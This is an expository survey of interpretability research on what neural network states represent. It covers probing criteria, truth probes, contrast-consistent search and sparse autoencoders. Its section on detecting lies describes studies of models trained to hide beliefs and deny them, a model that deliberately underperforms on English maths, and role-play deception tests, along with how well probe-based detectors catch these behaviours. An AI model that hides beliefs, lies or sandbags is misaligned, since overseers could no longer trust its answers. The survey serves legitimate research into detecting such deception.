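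This gives a plausible answer for the dog classifier. Training rewarded the answer "dog" on dogs and penalised it on horses. The direction's correlation with dogs explains the classifier's success, and its correlation with badly lit horses explains some of its failures, so the direction represents dogs. But the training data limit how precisely we can say what it represents. If every dog in the data wore a collar and no horse did, the correlation with collars would explain the success equally well.

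In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for interpretability researchers, John and Steve conclude from function theories that finding out what a state represents requires studying what training optimised it for, as well as what it does in the finished network. A reader objected that history is irrelevant because we can judge a state by the predictions it leads to. Suppose an observer's "horse" state becomes active when it sees a cow at night. If the observer confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse, it has made a mistake. If it gives equal odds to brown fur and black-and-white spots, the state may mean "horse or cow at night". This test also works for Swampman. But it requires us to know what the predictions are about, which is easier for a system that outputs its predictions than for a frog.

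### Testing for misrepresentation

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns several of these ideas into experiments. Harding divides a network at a chosen layer into an encoder, which turns a sentence s into an activation h(s), and a decoder, which turns h(s) into an output. In Harding's example, a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that the network is treating the noun "waltzes" as a verb.

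Harding proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property such as part of speech. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and an activation must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe that can tell nouns from verbs in new sentences satisfies the first criterion.

To test whether the network uses part of speech, the researcher applies an intervention that Harding calls "ablate". It changes an activation so that it carries less information about part of speech, as measured by the probe's uncertainty, and leaves everything else as intact as possible. Suppose the probe gives a word in a correctly judged sentence a 95% chance of being a noun and a 5% chance of being a verb, an uncertainty of 0.29 bits. Changing the activation until the probe gives 70% and 30% raises this to 0.88 bits. If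 the network uses part of speech, its output should get worse in a way that fits the missing information. Harding's example is a model completing "the man with the children". If the model gives "is" a 99% chance and "are" 1%, removing information about singular and plural should bring the two probabilities closer together. If the intervention instead produces 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", it has interfered with tense.

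An intervention called "modify" moves the probe's answer towards any label the researcher chooses. "Correct" moves it towards the true label and is used to test for misrepresentation. Suppose "waltzes" is a noun, but the probe gives that label a probability of 20%. Harding measures the distance from the truth as −log₂ of the true label's probability, so raising that probability to 60% reduces the distance from 2.32 bits to 0.74 bits. The researcher then runs the decoder on the changed activation. If BERT now gives the sentence a higher chance of being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented "waltzes". If nothing changes, the mistake may have come from somewhere else, or later layers may have compensated for the intervention.

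All of these interventions should leave other properties unchanged, such as the part of speech of "danced". Harding tests this by training probes for those properties and checking whether their outputs stay roughly the same. Amnesic probing may fail this test because it removes everything a linear probe can find about the target property, when a small reduction would do. Harding suggests adjusting the activation in small steps, with a penalty for changing the other probes' outputs. Another common method replaces the activation with one from a different sentence. This assumes that the other activation represents its own sentence correctly, which is the kind of thing the experiment is meant to test.

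No experiment can meet these standards perfectly. Nobody knows exactly how the decoder reads an activation, so the probes are only plausible stand-ins for the decoder, and the researcher has to decide which other properties to check. The standards also test a content that the researcher has already proposed. If two properties go together in the training data and no intervention can change one without the other, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which one the activations represent. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) gives the visual example of a network that may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane.

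Harding's test for misrepresentation also depends on the task, because the task determines what counts as a better output. Suppose BERT had learned to reproduce the judgements of an annotator who rejected every sentence like the one about waltzes. Changing the activation to represent "waltzes" as a noun would then make BERT's output worse, so the original activation would no longer count as a misrepresentation.

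### Information, usability and use

Researchers who disagree about whether a state is a representation may be asking different questions about it. *Use and usability*, an April 2026 review by Baker, Lange and colleagues, sorts the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation" into three levels. Suppose the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, responds in just the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces.

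At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about. A person's heart rate represents their excitement, and the face area represents "faces or face-like objects". This level is useful for asking what information is present and how a system arranges it, but it can't count a representation as wrong. For example, people wearing glasses that flip the image reach for objects on the wrong side, yet their visual states carry as much information about the objects' positions as anyone else's, so at Level 1 those states are not errors.

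Level 2 requires that the information be useful for some goal, in a format that the system could use, or both. If the goal is to recognise people, responding to an outlet is a mistake. A typical study at this level trains a linear probe, and such research can explain how a system might perform a task. But researchers have to assume what the goal is and which formats the rest of the system can use, and Level 2 provides no way to settle disagreements about either.

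At Level 3, the system must use the state. Electrical stimulation of the face area makes people see face-like images, and damage to it impairs their recognition of faces. Such evidence can show how the system works and which state caused a particular mistake, but it can't by itself determine content. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a brain region called the optic tectum drives a frog's attempts to catch prey, yet the argument over whether the frog's state represents "frog food" or "small moving objects" continues. Level 3 also leaves out states that will matter only later, like a memorised phrase in a language the person hasn't yet learned.

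Baker and colleagues think each level suits different research, so they don't rank them. But readers can easily mistake a claim supported at one level for a claim at another. At a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they thought at and which they published at. Some said they published at a lower level than they thought at, and nobody said they published at a higher one. In interpretability, a successful steering experiment moves a claim from Level 2 to Level 3, but as in the frog example, what the state is about can still be unsettled.

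### Does a language model track the world or the text?

Suppose a language model processes a report that it is raining in Paris. A state becomes active, and later layers use it to predict words such as "umbrella". This state could be about the weather or only about the text.

The case for saying that a language model's internal states are about text is that the first and largest stage of training rewards only next-word prediction. This is one way to understand Emily Bender and colleagues' 2021 description of language models as "stochastic parrots". Steve, the philosopher in the dialogue on misrepresentation, says that a model that outputs "the earth is flat" may be doing well at its own job of predicting the next word. He compares the output to a false sentence in Wikipedia, which misrepresents the world only through the people who read it.

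Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can give a model's states the function of tracking the world. Training works like natural selection because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. Unlike mutations, changes to weights aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this matters for function. They also argue that tracking the world can be a means of predicting text, since some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words in a physics textbook. Similarly, natural selection rewards frogs for leaving offspring, but nobody concludes that their visual states represent offspring.

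This shows that a system can represent something other than what its training rewards, but not that a language model's states represent the world. Much text is fictional or mistaken. To predict a pamphlet arguing that the Earth is flat, a model has to track what the pamphlet's author would write, even when it is false. On Millikan's theory, the content of the rain state depends on the occasions when it helped later layers predict the next word. Those occasions include novels in which it rains, so the content would seem to be "this text describes rain", and a false weather report wouldn't make the state wrong. Neander's theory probably gives the same answer, because training could favour a response to rain only to the extent that rain affected the text. Judging the state by the model's predictions also suggests that the state is about the text, since those predictions are about words.

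A model might have a separate state that is active only when a report is true, if this helped it predict other texts. Experiments on truth probes could test whether any model does. Experiments on Othello-GPT can't settle this, because a list of moves determines the position on the board, so tracking the game is the same as tracking the text.

Fine-tuning can change a model's task. Harding reports Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière's suggestion that it encourages models to perform tasks that involve the world. If people reward a model for true answers, a state that leads it to a false answer has failed at that task. But Goldstein and Levinstein describe this stage of training as teaching models to tell people what they want to hear. To the extent that they are right, a model needs to track only what its raters believe.

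Content might also depend on structure. Williams and colleagues point to theories in which states represent a domain because the relations among the states match the relations within the domain. Goldstein and Levinstein describe experiments in which GPT-3, given a few examples linking shades of red to numerical colour values, could then give the values for shades of blue. GPT-3 could also learn from examples to use direction words in rotated grids, where "left" and "right" no longer had their usual meanings. The same structure therefore fitted more than one arrangement, and the examples determined which one applied. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that some other condition may be needed, along with structure, to settle what a state is about.

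The theories give these answers for the rain state:

| Theory | What fixes the content | What the rain state is about | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | What the state reliably goes with | Rain, reports of rain or particular words | Several |
| Structure | Matching relations | Any domain with the same relations | Several |
| Function (Millikan) | What had to be so for the state to help its users | Text that describes rain | One |
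| Function (Neander) | What selection favoured a response to | Text that describes rain | One |
| Function (Shea) | Information that explains success at a learned task | The text if the task is prediction, or the weather if training rewards true answers | Depends on the task |

If Millikan and Neander can answer the objection that functions are themselves indeterminate, which is assumed in their entries, then a state's history fixes its target before anyone studies it. Shea's targets vary with the task, but the system's history, not the researcher, also determines the task.

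Harding lets the researcher specify the task, so the target depends on the researcher's purpose and is no longer canonical. But the researcher doesn't control the result. Once the task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical, only the experiment can show whether correcting "waltzes" improves BERT's output. A network can therefore misrepresent something without a canonical target, as long as the researcher specifies the task before seeing the result.

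## Do truth probes track truth or something that goes with it?

Truth is a hard test case for probes because many other properties correlate with it. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, but it is also widely believed, likely to occur in text, easy to check online and what most people would say if asked. A probe that tracks any of these properties will score well on familiar facts. This is a version of the disjunction problem, but here researchers can write new statements in which truth and the other properties do not all occur together, and see which one the probe tracks.

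### Labelled statements

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected about 6,000 true and false statements on six topics, including animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth, so a probe couldn't succeed by learning about a single topic. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B, a Meta language model, and added statements about capital cities. Their probes classified 69% to 97% of the test statements correctly, depending on the topic and the layer.

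They then tested probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would score 50%.

| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann also trained the probes on the original statements from the topic they were testing and on labelled negations from the other topic.

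If the probes had tracked truth, they would have scored about 82% on the negated scientific facts, as they did on the originals. Probes that ignored the word "not" would have given each negated statement the same answer as its original and scored about 18%. The actual scores fall between the two, so the probes were doing neither. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some other property that correlated with truth in the training data.

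Researchers can fix this particular failure. *Truth is universal*, a later response to it, reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. But Levinstein and Herrmann list many other properties a probe might track, such as being true and commonly believed, being true or asserted in textbooks, and being accepted by the scientific community. Researchers can rule out popular belief by testing the probe on statements that most people wrongly believe. Scientific acceptance is much harder to rule out, because researchers can only use statements they can label with confidence, which excludes ones like "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices." On the statements that remain, scientific acceptance and truth almost always coincide.

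Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because a probe learns to predict labels. One of Azaria and Mitchell's statements was that humans have five senses, which many people believe but isn't clearly true. If enough labels follow popular belief instead of truth, a probe for popular belief will score higher than a probe for truth.

### Consistency without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth without any labels. They relied on a logical property of truth: if a statement is true, its negation is false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run both through a model and record the activations. The most obvious difference between the texts is the last word, so they subtract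 the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text. A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the right-hand term penalises the smaller of the two probabilities. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, while outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

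The method was 71.2% accurate on average across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy stayed above 80%. The method therefore seemed to find something that the model's answers didn't reveal.

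In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the loss can't single out truth. A perfect probe for truth gives "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals" probabilities of 1 and 0, so its loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min(1, 0)² = 0. If Alice believes cats are not mammals, a perfect probe for her opinion gives the same statements probabilities of 0 and 1, and its loss is also [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min(0, 1)² = 0. A perfect probe for any property that sorts questions into two groups has zero loss too, even if the property has nothing to do with their answers. For ten questions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of "yes" or "no" answers, and all of them have zero loss.

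The theorem doesn't prove that a linear probe can compute all these properties from a model's activations, or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested the method on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They used prompts about whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of them instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

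In a more realistic test, they added a sentence giving Alice's opinion of the review, again chosen at random as positive or negative. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In another test, they stated in the prompt that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies, although the prompt didn't include her opinion of those texts.

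Farquhar and colleagues point out that their results have more than one explanation. The probes in the film review test may have been tracking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the last word of the prompt, which requires no representation of Alice's opinion. One model trained to follow instructions also needed several emphatic repetitions of the opinion before the effect was as clear. But probes trained with labels still worked well, so the model hadn't lost the information about the reviews. The consistency loss just didn't favor that information over whatever else was prominent.

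### Four standards for a belief

Neither accuracy nor consistency was enough to identify truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether a model's internal state is like a belief. A belief-like state is one the model uses to mark statements as true or false, and the model then uses these marks to work out what to output. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

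| Standard | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | States unrelated to truth, such as one for "Banana" |
| Coherence | It respects negation, "and" and rephrasing | States that follow the wording of a sentence |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for every subject | Separate markers for cities, numbers and so on |
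| Use | The model relies on it as one would rely on a belief | Information that a probe can find but the model ignores |

Coherence includes more than logic. A state that marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require perfect coherence, since people don't have it either.

Uniformity is the most practical of the standards. If a model represented truth differently for every subject, it might still track truth in some sense, but a probe trained on statements about cities couldn't be used to identify its beliefs about medicine. Some evidence suggests that models fall short of this standard. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the truth direction can differ even between positive and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that what counts as uniform depends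 on the available methods, so a state that appears scattered when studied with a linear probe might appear uniform with a better tool.

An example from their earlier paper best shows why use matters. Suppose you forecast share prices by asking your uncle, who is always wrong, and reversing his answer. Your forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what he says, but they are the opposite of what he believes. A probe can likewise produce accurate answers from a model's activations without reporting what the model treats as true. To test for use, a researcher can push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, it was probably relying on the original activation.

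Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for beliefs than for grammar, because a belief's effect depends on what else is going on in the model. True beliefs help both honest and deceptive models, but the two produce different text. Chalmers (2025) similarly notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system representing the outbreak of a war might believe it has happened, want it to happen, or suppose it for the sake of argument. Checking the representation's accuracy helps to rule out goals, which are often not yet true, but distinguishing a belief from a supposition requires checking how the system uses the representation.

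Even together, the four standards may not single out truth. A state that tracked what well-informed writers would assert could be accurate on settled facts, respect negation, cover every subject and help the model predict text. Researchers could use common misconceptions to show that such a state doesn't track popular opinion. To show that it doesn't track truth, they would need statements that well-informed writers accept but that the researchers know to be false, and they will rarely have any. Truth is still a definite target, since whether cats are mammals was settled before anyone trained a probe, but the evidence doesn't establish that the state tracks truth rather than what well-informed writers would assert.

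### Is a correlated property good enough?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts that a probe for a property z, such as truth, may instead be detecting a correlated property z*, but argues that probes are still useful. If every probe fails, that is good evidence that the model has information about neither z nor z*. If a probe succeeds, the model's internal state carries information about z, even if only through its correlation with z*. Yetman compares this to V1, an early visual area of the brain. Cells in V1 respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain processes their signals as information about objects.

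Yetman is right that the state carries information about z, but how much depends on which statements we consider. Suppose half the statements in a collection are true, and z* agrees with truth on 90% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. Knowing z* then reduces our uncertainty about whether a statement is true from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. In another such collection, where z* agrees with truth only half the time, knowing z* doesn't reduce our uncertainty at all. People most want a truth probe for claims they can't check themselves, and they can't tell whether z* still agrees with truth for those claims.

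The comparison with V1 is convincing because we know more about V1 than what its activity correlates with. Later brain areas use its signals to recognise objects and reach for them, and the link between patterns of light and objects holds in most scenes an animal encounters. But nobody had shown that LLaMA used the states Levinstein and Herrmann's probes found, and their correlation with truth did not hold when "not" was added to statements.

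If later layers used such a state as a marker of truth, the state could be about truth, and its errors on negated statements could count as misrepresentations. Yetman also relies on this kind of evidence. On his account, a state represents z if it carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to z, and the state has a causal role in that behaviour. But changing the state affects z and z* together unless the researcher finds cases that separate them, and Yetman deliberately leaves open how a state's content is fixed. The reply therefore shows that a probe's success is worth following up, but not that the probe has found a representation of truth.

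### Detecting lies

A lie detector needs more than a truth probe, because a model that says something false may be mistaken. On a common definition, a model lies if it says something false while believing it to be false. The evidence that probes can detect this has weakened. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold. Correcting it reduced the detection rate to 73.2%.

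Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then tested four lie detectors on 31 models. They told each model to be honest or to lie about trivia questions it could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. Next, they trained models to have a hidden belief or habit and to deny it when asked. One of these models assumes the user is a woman but says it has no information about the user's gender.

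The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe (Goldowsky-Dill's method) | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
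| Unrelated questions | Replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The Apollo probe kept some of its signal, since it still scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer 75% of the time, down from 91%. Part of the problem was therefore the threshold, which the researchers had set so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary replies. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the same behaviour about gender in a model without this training, the Apollo probe was still near chance, so training wasn't the only cause, and the probe seems to generalise poorly to this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training probably did make the difference for that probe.

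The fourth detector, a language model that reads the subject's written reasoning as well as its answer, scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the comparison favours it. To count a denial as a lie, Cooney and colleagues had to know that the model believed the opposite, and they established this mainly by keeping only cases where the belief appeared in the written reasoning. They acknowledge that this is circular, since showing that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection.

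They also looked for the beliefs in new tasks. A model that believes the user is a woman should translate "I went" into French as "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. The better of their two base models acted on the gender it had learned in 78% of such cases. This is good evidence of a belief that goes beyond the training examples, but some of the labels may still be wrong.

### What would settle whether a model is deceptive?

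Deception raises a further difficulty because it depends on intentions as well as beliefs. Berger (2026) points out in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that a model can also mislead someone without saying anything false, so a probe for false statements could miss the deception.

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples that they can label as deceptive or honest without relying on the detector. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have such examples. The paper is about strategic deception, where a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be deceiving its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. We could find out by watching what the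 dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to mislead her.

Role-play makes labels uncertain in a different way. In one published test, the prompt tells a model that it is guarding secret documents under the White House and that the President is asking about a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, which the test counts as dishonest. But it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would.

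A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. If Gemini still believed that it was Gemini, its claim to be Qwen was a lie. But it was very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, whereas telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the characters in the White House test and similar tests. Smith and colleagues think the prompt had really changed Gemini's belief, in which case a detector would be right not to flag the claim as a lie.

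Researchers can clearly label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning includes an intention to deceive. But if they rely on that reasoning alone, they will label deceptive responses as honest whenever it doesn't mention the deception. Training a belief into a model doesn't avoid the labeling problem either, because someone still has to check that the model has acquired the belief.

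Researchers also disagree about what it takes for a model to have a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal state that marks statements as true. Smith and colleagues say that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps us predict its behaviour. On their view, a model could have a belief without any single state for a probe to find, just as a chess program can often play a certain kind of attack without having a feature for it. Predicting behaviour also requires some idea of what the system wants. We can usually guess this for an animal, but we know much less about what, if anything, a language model wants.

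There may not always be a fact about exactly what a model believes or intends. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who says they left their keycard at home. It may be indeterminate whether they believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house. Some attributions would still be wrong, since the person clearly doesn't believe the card is at the office. But a probe trained to separate finer descriptions of a model's beliefs or intentions might have no correct answers to match.

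Researchers can get around this by testing detectors against something measurable. One of Cooney and colleagues' models deliberately does badly at maths questions in English but not in other languages. Researchers can establish that difference without deciding what the model believes, then check whether a detector picks it out. Cooney and colleagues think current detectors might help with audits of this kind, but don't think they can support confident claims about what a model believes.

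## Is there one correct list of features inside a network?

A probe for truth or deception starts from a concept that a researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of latents first, and researchers then work out what each one represents. In the two-neuron example, the method decomposed the recipe's activation into "cookery" rather than "French plus sport" because it penalized total activity. If every reasonable method produced the same list, researchers could fairly say they had found the network's own features, called a canonical decomposition. But if the list changes with the method, it may reflect the method as much as the network.

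### The strong feature hypothesis

Much of the early enthusiasm for SAEs rested on what is now called the strong feature hypothesis, the view that everything a network computes consists of operations on features, and that each feature is a direction with a meaning people can understand on its own. If so, a long enough list of features would describe the whole computation. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) quotes the hope that researchers could "identify and enumerate over all features in a model" and so check, for example, that "a model will never lie". That check would require a complete list and some reason to trust it over other possible lists.

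Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, the properties that one correct list of features would need. A unique set has no equally good variants, a complete one includes every feature needed to explain the network, and an atomic one contains nothing that splits into smaller features. Single neurons had already failed as candidates, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

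### Larger lists

The number of latents a researcher chooses for an SAE affects what it finds. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a latent that was active on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. Dividing up something the smaller SAE already covered in this way is called feature splitting. A larger SAE can also find something new. A later SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one had missed altogether.

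Leask and colleagues invented SAE stitching to tell these cases apart. Because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum, a researcher can add one latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it novel. If the error rises, the sum now counts the same information twice. The researcher then replaces the smaller SAE's similar latents with their counterparts from the larger SAE.

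Trying every combination would take far too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity. It is 1 for two directions that coincide, 0 for two at right angles, and close to 0 for almost any two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. They counted a latent in the larger SAE as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7 for GPT-2 Small or 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. They chose these thresholds after exploratory tests.

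Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. One of these novel latents was active on the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. Leask and colleagues could turn one SAE into the next size up by adding the novel latents and then swapping the rest, and the error fell on average at each stage. The smaller SAEs were clearly incomplete. This doesn't rule out a complete list at some larger size, but the error was still falling at the largest size they tried, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304.

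Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues explain why with an example of coloured shapes. An SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, one for each colour and shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. This lowers the penalty on activity. If "blue" and "square" are directions of length one at right angles, two separate latents have a total activity of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with an activity of √2, or about 1.41.

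To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first SAE's latents instead of on activations. It represented 49,152 directions using 2,304 meta-latents, with about four for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The one for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

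This is good evidence that many latents aren't atomic, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The Einstein latent could therefore combine shared components, such as "scientist", with something specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise choosing an SAE's size to suit the task.

### Absorption

Favoring fewer active latents can also make a latent that looks clear unreliable. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the SAE can use one fewer active latent by building the L direction into the "lion" latent and leaving the general one off. David Chanin and colleagues named this absorption in 2024. Someone who reads the texts on which the general latent is most active will label it "starts with L", but it will stay off for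 "lion" and any other word whose latent has absorbed the L direction.

Absorption also makes it risky to infer from an inactive latent that the network lacks the corresponding information. When the "starts with L" latent is inactive, the network may still represent the first letter, with another latent encoding it.

### Different seeds

Paulo and Belrose tested whether the list of features is unique by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. Since the order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, they used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least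 0.7.

Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M with 32,768 latents shared 42% of their features, and two trained on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 latents shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs from nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given its description predicted with 86.5% accuracy where it would be active. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE was nearly unrelated to it.

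They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. This is reasonable as a warning about current SAEs, but it goes further than the experiment supports. SAE training can settle on many different solutions, each better than any similar one, so disagreement between runs doesn't show that no solution is best. Longer training increased the overlap, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from stopping too early. Overlap was also higher for SAEs trained with a penalty on total activity than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active, and earlier studies of small SAEs with such a penalty had found more than 90% overlap. The disagreement may therefore depend partly on the training method.

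### Random baselines

Agreement between SAEs would mean little if an SAE could perform as well without learning much about the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with ones whose encoder or decoder stays frozen at random values. On a test in which a probe may use five latents to predict a concept, the frozen versions scored only 3–8% lower. Another version, whose decoder directions could move only a little from their random starting points, preserved the language model's predictions about as well as ordinary trained SAEs, and sometimes better.

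Another control randomises the network and trains the SAE normally. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes such an experiment by Heap and colleagues. In several settings, SAEs trained on networks with random weights had overall interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real models. A random network still preserves information about which words are in the text, so an SAE can find latents that respond to recognisable kinds of text even though the network has learned nothing.

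These results show that a high score isn't evidence of having found the network's own features. Trained directions may still be better than random ones, and the scores may be too crude to detect the difference. Chanin audited the standard set of tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that two shouldn't be used. Scores on the others vary more from one seed to the next than researchers had assumed. Even the most reliable test, a form of the probing test, is poor at distinguishing variants of the same type of SAE.

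### Curves and shifting sets

The list might also be unstable because directions are the wrong thing to list. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations for days, years, ages, temperatures and colours, and found that the activations for each concept lay along a smooth curve or surface. Moving an activation along the curve from Wednesday towards Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

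An SAE can represent a curve compactly, with a few latents that are active along its whole length, or with many latents that are each active on one stretch. The five types of SAE that Bhalla and colleagues trained did something in between, using many overlapping latents, far more than the curve needed. Among the latents for years, some were active on every tenth year and tracked the last digit, while others tracked the decade.

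They suggest that SAEs with different seeds may be covering the same curve in different, equally valid ways. For example, if the activations for a concept lie on a circle in a plane, four directions a quarter-turn apart can reconstruct every point, with at most two active at once. Rotating all four by ten degrees gives another set that works equally well, and nothing about the circle makes either set more correct. Two SAEs could therefore represent the same circle without sharing a single latent. On this account, there might be a canonical list of curves and surfaces, but not of directions.

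Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, found a different kind of instability, in which latents are active on one text but not on a closely related one. They compared phrases such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Across 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, adding adjectives typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun. If latents worked like a checklist, "yellow shovel" would keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for yellow, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

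SAEs designed to reduce absorption lost latents in much the same way, which suggests that the loss isn't just a more specific latent taking over from "shovel". Around 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active at an earlier layer, so the network had computed the information, but it no longer showed up. Some loss would be expected even from a correct list, because features that track grammar should change depending on whether a noun comes straight after "a" or after an adjective. Bolik and colleagues have a strong case against reading latents as a checklist of an object's properties, but their results are weaker evidence about whether one right list exists.

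### The atomic theory

Three researchers at Cornell have made the most developed case that it does. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, begin with a postulate:

f(x) = Az(x)

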